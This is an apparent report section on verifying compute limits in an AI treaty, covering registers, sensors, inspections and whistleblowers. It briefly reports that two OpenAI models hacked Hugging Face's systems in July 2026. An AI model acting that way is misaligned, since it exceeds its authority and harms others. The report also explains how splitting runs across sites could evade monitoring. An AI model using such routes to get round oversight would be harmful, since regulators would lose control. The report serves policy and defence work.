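The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1976, dealt with underground explosions for purposes such as excavation. It limited a single explosion to 150 kilotons. A group of explosions could exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side could identify each one and measure its yield, and no group could exceed 1.5 megatons.

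The treaty counted explosions as a group if successive ones were no more than five seconds apart and their locations could be connected by straight lines of no more than 40 km each. The lines could form a chain, so four explosions in a row, each 40 km from the next, were one group even though the ends were 120 km apart. Executive Order 14110 used the same kind of chain for machines connected indirectly.

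A compute treaty could borrow the rule that allowed a larger combined total only when outsiders could measure the parts. A run split across several sites would be allowed the full limit if inspectors could measure each site's contribution, and a lower limit if they couldn't.

The treaty's distance and time limits wouldn't work for AI training. Two explosions 41 km apart with no other explosion between them didn't count as a group, but this did little harm, because two separate 150-kiloton explosions don't add up to a test of a 300-kiloton bomb. But two sites that train copies of a model and average them do produce the combined result, at any distance and even with long pauses between exchanges. There is also no practical experience with the group rule, because both countries had ended their programmes of peaceful explosions before the treaty entered into force in December 1990.

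#### Plants and national stocks

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to a full set of limits. Each state may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, those on Schedule 1, for permitted purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. It also may not acquire more than one tonne in a year. For compute, the limit on holdings corresponds to a limit on capacity, measured in FLOP/s, and the limit on yearly acquisition corresponds to a limit on work, measured in FLOP.

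Individual sites have their own limits, below the national ceiling. A state may have a single small-scale facility for producing these chemicals, with reaction vessels of up to 100 litres each and 500 litres in total. Certain other facilities may make up to 10 kg a year. States don't have to declare laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. It would take more than 10,000 such laboratories to make one tonne, so undeclared production could hardly take a state over the ceiling.

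The margin in MIRI's draft is much smaller, since ten exempt clusters of 16 H100s could together exceed the limit for a run in about ten weeks. A treaty that followed the chemical example would set the exemption so low that thousands of exempt clusters together stayed below that limit. That would probably mean controlling individual H100s, which MIRI considers hard to enforce.

For the less dangerous chemicals on Schedule 2, the convention requires declarations from plant sites that handle more than a set quantity, from 1 kg to one tonne depending on the chemical. States also declare national totals for production, use, imports and exports, but the convention doesn't limit them. A compute treaty could start the same way, with states reporting and comparing national totals before they agree on any limit.

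### What a national ceiling on compute would do

A national ceiling can't replace a limit on individual runs, because ordinary uses of AI need far more compute than one prohibited run. A country allowed a million H100-equivalents, about a fifteenth of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total in January 2026, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days at 40 per cent of peak speed, and one of 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 minutes. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to take the whole country a year, the ceiling would have to be about 8,000 H100-equivalents, which is fewer than many single data centres hold.

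Under national ceilings, a developer could also combine several countries' allowances in one training run. If three countries may each perform 10²⁷ FLOP of training a year, the run could use 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Limits on battleships didn't have this problem, because two navies couldn't each build half of a ship and then join the halves.

A ceiling can slow a state that decides to break the treaty. Arms control specialists call such a move breakout, and Scher and colleagues use the term for an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a state 29 days with 100,000 H100-equivalents, compared with three days with a million. The longer run would give other states more time to notice and respond.

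Articles IV and V of MIRI's draft set no national ceiling. The draft relies instead on moving chips into declared facilities, where other states can watch them and, if necessary, disable them. Each state would have to submit a register of its covered clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips and the links between them, and update it at least every 90 days. Adding up the quantities would provide the figures for a ceiling, since it would give a national total for all chips except those in clusters below the size limit.

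To set a ceiling on a country's total, negotiators would have to decide whether rented chips count towards the country that hosts them or the country of the user. Applying both rules would count the same chips twice, as with company totals. A chip's location is easier to inspect than its user. Counting by location also suits a limit on breakout, because the host state can seize chips in its territory regardless of the rental contract.

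Negotiators would also have to agree on each country's share, and the naval precedent is discouraging. Japan resented its smaller total and, after failing to obtain equality with the United States and Britain, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. Limits on runs avoid disputes over shares because the same number can apply to everyone.

### Correct totals that miss powerful models

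Capable models can fall below the limit even when every operation is counted correctly. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people outside the company generally overestimate the compute it uses for training. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some used considerably less. McCandlish wrote on X that these included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". The figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a follow-up post described in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

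The company had led observers to expect otherwise. In a note quoted by Willison (2025), Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, said Anthropic had told him by early March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Many later models became far more capable while staying below 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much.

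The statement covers only "most" models, so some may be above the line. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would still apply to the strongest models of 2026, but not to many of those just behind them.

McCandlish also blames reliance on the 10²⁶ line for keeping a security incident outside SB 53's reporting requirement. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A California State Assembly committee analysis quotes a report that they carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the incident not to have met SB 53's reporting threshold.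 The 10²⁶ line may not be the only reason, because SB 53 also restricts reportable incidents to certain kinds of harm and danger.

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers' models, which would match California's threshold to the EU's. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, US bills have tended to set a high training threshold, inspired by Executive Order 14110.

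The lower a treaty sets the limit on a training run, the smaller the sites its authority has to find. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent of peak speed takes about 29,000 H100-equivalents. A run of 10²⁵ takes 2,900, and one of 10²⁴ takes 290. On MIRI's estimates, a limit of 10²⁵ therefore falls in the range where detection becomes doubtful, even if the developer does not split the run.

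The LessWrong post calls the news bad for most proposed international agreements that depend on checking compute. One commenter adds that secret projects must be easier than some planners had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. Vladimir_Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient, so a model of that level would still need about 10²⁶. These are an outsider's estimates, but the reply is right to focus on the compute needed, because a limit should depend on the least compute anyone needs to build a dangerous model, and that amount keeps falling.

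MIRI anticipated part of this problem. In its notes on Article IV, it writes that it would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. The draft therefore combines its compute limits with a ban on research into better algorithms, and sets its cap at 10²⁴, a hundredth of the threshold McCandlish discussed. Anthropic's figures are an argument against a cap of 10²⁶, but much weaker evidence against one of 10²⁴, since "considerably less" than 10²⁶ could still be many times MIRI's limit.

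McCandlish recommends that regulators also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. California is moving in that direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises a review that recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and a power to cap the use of AI to develop its own successors. Such rules would apply to a dangerous model below the compute threshold, though tests during training happen after the developer has used part of the compute.

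Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms, and it doesn't depend on how many sites took part in training. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The hypothetical model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning would have the same pretraining loss if it had no reinforcement learning at all.

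AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even this much had a downside. Before that disclosure, outsiders had to guess how many leading models were below 10²⁶. A treaty can avoid that uncertainty by requiring companies to report training runs well below its cap. MIRI's draft sets the reporting threshold at one hundredth of the cap, partly so that the technical body can see how capable smaller models are becoming and lower the cap in time.

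## Checking the totals across borders

An inspector at one site can count the chips there and compare the number with the site's limit. But no single site shows the total for a training run, a company or a country. To calculate a total, a treaty body needs a figure from every site, evidence that each figure is right, and evidence that no site is missing. In the six-site example, a state that perfectly inspected both zones on its territory would still know only a third of the total.

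*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in a similar way. States have to verify that operators use declared chips as they claim, and that nobody makes large-scale use of undeclared chips, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. A violator can evade whichever check is weakest, so careful inspections of declared sites achieve little if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

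Splitting a run makes that search much larger. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that divides 100,000 H100s among 20 sites. Authorities can probably detect very large sites, but they would then also have to watch sites of 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily afford to split a run even if this cost 30 per cent more, and conclude that even small advances in distributed training could require "very invasive monitoring".

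A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 US homes. About 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, so power use is a poor guide to which ones to inspect. Scher and Thiergart think a search for data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Scher's later paper with other MIRI researchers gives a less cautious figure of 10,000. Both figures are judgements rather than test results.

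The lower a treaty's limit, the more complete the total has to be. Epoch AI estimates the world total at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. A treaty body that missed 1 per cent of them would miss 150,000, slightly more than the whole six-site run uses. To rule out a six-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed, it could miss at most about 16,000, or 0.1 per cent. For MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it could miss only 160, or 0.001 per cent.

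The table shows how long the main measures would take to prepare. The last row comes from Samar Ansari's taxonomy of 20 hardware measures in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and the other rows come from Scher and Thiergart.

| Measure | Estimated time | What it adds to a total |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Under a year | Capacity by owner and country |
| Inspectors count and identify chips | Under a year | Confirmation of the register's entry for one site |
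| Satellite images | Under a year | Possible sites missing from the register |
| Joint monitoring of a data centre's entrances | Under two years | A count that stays valid between visits |
| Sensor readings compared with a reference | Under two years | Evidence of whether a site's chips are training |
| Location checks by signal timing | Two to four years | Rough locations without a visit |
| Secure processors added next to existing chips | One to three years | Records of computation from many sites |
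| Counters built into new chips | 18 months to four years, then four years to spread | Operations performed by each chip |

Scher and Thiergart's estimates date from November 2024 and assume strong political support. Two years later the technical tools still weren't ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the LessWrong user David (in Somerville), a non-expert who surveyed the field, writes that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

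### A register of chips

A register would list each AI chip with its owner and location, and owners would report every sale or move. An authority could then add up capacity by owner or by country without visiting every site. This sum would only be an upper bound on the capacity used for training, because the register wouldn't show who rents a chip or what it computes. In the six-site example, the register would list the two cloud providers but not the developer. To find the developer's total, the authority would also need the providers' customer records.

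Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register of AI chips when they wrote, although millions of the chips already existed. New chips would be easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones and inspectors could follow the chips from there to the data centres. For older chips, an authority would have to combine owners' reports with sales records, inspections and intelligence.

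A register should be good at catching false reports by companies, because those reports would conflict with the seller's records. Foreign suppliers would hold similar records for a state that buys its chips abroad. If a state makes its own chips, there are no foreign sales records to check, so other states would want inspectors in its factories. Ansari warns that control through hardware depends on chip production staying concentrated, and that the period in which this holds is getting shorter.

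Chips could also report their locations. A chip would respond to signals from servers at known places, and the response times would show roughly where it was. This would update the register without a visit, but only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies each chip. Some chips, including the H100, already have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure against the most capable states.

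### Fewer, declared sites

MIRI's draft gives states 120 days to bring their covered clusters into declared facilities. With fewer sites, the treaty body has fewer figures to add up, and inspectors can stay at each one. Inspectors need to stay because the draft's register updates come only every 90 days, while a developer working at the speed of the six-site run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 20 days. Cameras and jointly monitored entrances would keep each count valid between updates, and the START nuclear treaty is a precedent for this monitoring.

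Declared sites also make it possible to restrict the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still be used to answer questions in text, but the groups couldn't exchange training updates fast enough to train a model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the links from the network equipment without seeing any code. The slow links would hamper permitted services that send a lot of data, such as those that produce images or video. Low-communication training has advanced since Scher and Thiergart made the proposal, so the links would now have to be slower than they did then.

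No treaty yet requires consolidation, but cloud providers already gather many customers' work in large data centres. A government can order its companies to move their chips, and Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or cheap shared facilities for small owners. Between states, the main benefit of consolidation is that violations are easier to prove. If every large group of chips has to be at a declared site, a large group found anywhere else is a violation, and inspectors don't have to prove it was working with other sites.

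### Checking what the chips did

Researchers call the basic method compute accounting. Inspectors estimate how much work all known chips could have done, subtract the work they have verified, and check whether the remainder is too small for a prohibited run. For several sites, the remainder is R = Σ (Cᵢ × uᵢ × t) − V. Here Cᵢ is the peak capacity of site i in FLOP/s, uᵢ is the share of that capacity its chips could reach in practice, t is the period in seconds, and V is the verified work at all sites in FLOP.

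A country with a million H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of peak speed could perform 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Inspectors would have to verify 97 per cent of that work to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 99.97 per cent to rule out one of 10²⁴ FLOP. Raising the estimate of practical speed from 40 to 45 per cent would add 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the work left unverified. Baker and colleagues list this estimate among the open research problems.

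The treaty body also has to add up the unverified remainders from different countries. If three countries each have 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of unverified work, each can truthfully report that it has too little left for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but together they have enough for one.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A full version of any layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so one could make up for the failure of another. However, Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They based these findings on published research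 and 18 expert interviews.

Baker and colleagues designed the layers for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, wherever the chips are. This fits a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, which about 29,000 H100-equivalents would reach in 100 days, but not MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 290 would reach in the same time. Baker and colleagues write that checks on smaller uses would have to be more precise and more intrusive.

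#### Repeating part of the work

An operator could record enough about each job for inspectors to repeat part of it in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the chips did the declared work. If a run was split across sites, inspectors would also need the updates that arrived from the other sites, so an accurate record of one site's work would reveal the others. The method requires access to code and models, and Scher and Thiergart think it could take years of cooperation to build a data centre that rival states both trust.

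*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more recent design that tries to reduce the need for trust. Devices copy network traffic, and a separate computing environment turns it into a disclosure in a format the two sides have agreed in advance. Security comes from repeated calculation, cross-checks and physical monitoring, so neither side has to trust any digital component.

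#### Sensors

Sensors outside the chips reveal less about a company's secrets. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current that a chip drew while idle, training or running finished models. Kimpson built a monitor by fitting a statistical model only to the permitted work, so it needed no examples of cheating. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short recordings of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous use, it detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

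The monitor depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. If that recording is unsound, the monitor can miss training without raising an alarm, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. The monitor can show that chips at a site are training, but not which model they are training or how much compute other sites have contributed, so it cannot show by itself whether a run exceeds a treaty's size limit.

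Automatic classification has similar limits. Ansari cites a system that used measurements such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested such systems against operators who try to mislead them, and accuracy falls when a developer distributes training across several providers.

#### Cryptographic proofs and counters

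A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data behind it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. This could help account for chips that answer customers' questions, but it doesn't show what other chips were doing. Proofs of training are less advanced. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that current rules rely on companies' own reports because no technical means of verifying training exists, and that recent assessments describe zero-knowledge proofs as promising but impractical for the largest models.

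Counters inside the chips would give the most direct total, since an authority could add up the operations recorded at every site. H100s already have counters, but NVIDIA designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent. More secure versions would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. If training efficiency triples every year in the meantime, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take between 1.5 × 10²² and 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the time most chips have the counters. The limit would have to fall too, so the counters would have to detect much smaller runs than the ones that worry governments now.

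#### Banning training or limiting it

Checking how chips are used would be easier if a treaty banned large-scale training altogether, because inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips were running permitted models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in this approach but warns against putting most technical and political effort into it. The alternative is to verify that training stays within a FLOP limit. Lui considers this technically harder, but it would let some training continue. An aggregate limit needs this harder check, and a run number shared by all sites would be essential to it.

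All these technical checks should be more reliable against companies than against states, because companies depend on their government for permits and can't easily replace the equipment. A state might be able to alter chips or sensors before inspectors receive them. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for equipment that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than tamper-proof equipment.

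### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection lets one state request a visit to a place that another state hasn't declared. Scher and colleagues include these inspections among the ways to locate chips. The inspections are the main formal way to test whether a list of sites is complete, and they could also reveal links between sites. If inspectors visited two suspected sites at the same time, they could compare the models at each and examine the traffic between them.

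The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997. No state requested one in the first 25 years, so there is little evidence about how well they work between rivals. Within a country, regulators can already search companies' premises, often with a court's permission. But a foreign inspector needs the host state's consent at the time of the visit, even if the state has promised it in a treaty. If the state refuses, the refusal may be the only evidence other states get.

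The number of visits a treaty permits matters as much as the right to make them. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Suppose a country has 500 suitable buildings, 20 of which hold parts of a secret run, and inspectors choose at random. Three visits have a 12 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the 20, and seven visits have a 25 per cent chance. Challenge inspections therefore depend on other evidence about where to look.

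### Whistleblowers and interviews

Engineers who manage a split run know where its parts are, because they have to keep the sites working together. One engineer's report could give the treaty body the full list of sites and the total compute, which no other measure in the table provides directly. Staff who maintain the equipment at one site may know much less.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of AI developers who report serious dangers. A treaty would also need to protect contractors, cloud providers' staff and anyone who reports a breach of the compute limit. Baker and colleagues favour programmes with a narrow scope in which staff report confidentially to the verifying body, partly to protect trade secrets.

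Interviews could show inspectors where to look further, for example if staff at two data centres give different figures for the same project's compute. Baker and colleagues consider both interviews and whistleblowing relatively simple, but are uncertain how effective they would be. Whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie undetected.

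Company employees can often leave, hire a lawyer or speak to a regulator, but employees of a secret state project may face prison, and their families may be at risk. A treaty can require states to protect whistleblowers, but the state running the secret project would also be responsible for protecting them. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from state suppression, though none has been tried in an AI agreement.

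### National intelligence

States already gather intelligence without an inspected state's permission. Satellites can detect data centres and power supplies being built, but they probably can't show whether a building contains AI chips. Human sources, intercepted communications and purchasing records can show that several sites belong to one project, even if each looks ordinary by itself.

Intelligence gathering is the most important independent check on a state, since every other measure needs some cooperation from the state or people inside it. It is less useful for proving a violation to others, because a government may be unwilling to reveal how it learned about a site, and states that don't trust it may reject its evidence. MIRI's draft would let the United States and China verify compliance separately, which suits the states with the strongest intelligence services. Smaller members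 would have to rely on the treaty body or an ally.

According to Scher and Thiergart, hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to help develop the most advanced AI or its chips. Tracking them could reveal a secret project, but it would also mean monitoring people who have done nothing wrong.

### Secrecy, sovereignty and false alarms

Most of these measures reveal more than compliance. Records of chip use can show a company's methods or a government's priorities, and access to a data centre can expose weaknesses in its security. Daley argues that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. For example, better AI analysis finds more violations in the same records but also extracts more secrets from them. Hiding sensitive details leaves more doubt, which opponents of the treaty can use to demand further access.

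Sovereignty is especially a problem when a run is spread across several countries. Daley uses an agreement between the United States and China as a test case, but notes that a real one would need other states that host chips, cloud services and distributed training. If one of the three host countries in the six-site example hadn't joined, inspectors couldn't check a third of the compute. Military sites are another difficulty, and Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres out of them. They also prefer tracking chips to inspecting every sizeable data centre, because those inspections would include classified government networks that have no AI chips.

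More chips mean more false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 5,000 chips would raise about 13,600 a day, though one alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. Inspectors could wait until monitors on many chips at a site raised alarms together, as should happen during a large training run. But a treaty needs a rule for what happens after that, since an investigation may expose secrets at a compliant site. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training.

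### Whether a secret split run could last

Supporters of verification argue that a violator would have to get past many checks at once. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question the staff and examine the equipment. It concludes that combining simple methods "could make it extremely difficult to conduct unapproved training runs unnoticed". The argument is most convincing for companies and sites that inspectors already know about.

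More sites also give authorities more chances to discover one, and one discovery can lead to the others through staff, purchases or network traffic. If each of 20 secret sites has a 10 per cent chance of discovery in a year, authorities have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the chance per site is 2 per cent, the figure drops to 33 per cent. These figures assume that each discovery is independent, which is more plausible for a group of companies than for a state whose security service protects every site in the same way.

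Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about states. They think a state could probably hide individual clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips, which is why they emphasize registers and factories. They want verification to make violations much harder, for example by making a prohibited run take more than a hundred times as long, but they think weaker measures are useful in combination. They also warn that advanced AI could help states defeat checks designed before it existed, including cryptographic ones. They still think many agreements could be verified, even at short notice, if states grant enough access.

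How much doubt to accept is a political decision. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear verification to argue against planning for the worst case. A treaty can be worthwhile if it detects large violations early enough for other states to respond, even if it would miss small ones. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, expect the two countries to need more research and testing, involving officials and companies, before they can identify arrangements that both accept.

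Milton Mueller's objection about total control of distributed computing is strongest when the limit is low. Only a few companies and states have the 29,000 H100-equivalents needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so authorities can check those owners closely and leave everyone else alone. Universities and medium-sized companies can own the 290 needed for a 10²⁴ FLOP run of the same length, so authorities would have to account for nearly every AI chip in the world. Scher and Thiergart say verification would raise serious privacy problems if developers could pool even ordinary gaming hardware for large runs, although they expect that whistleblowers or intelligence services would notice an attempt on that scale.
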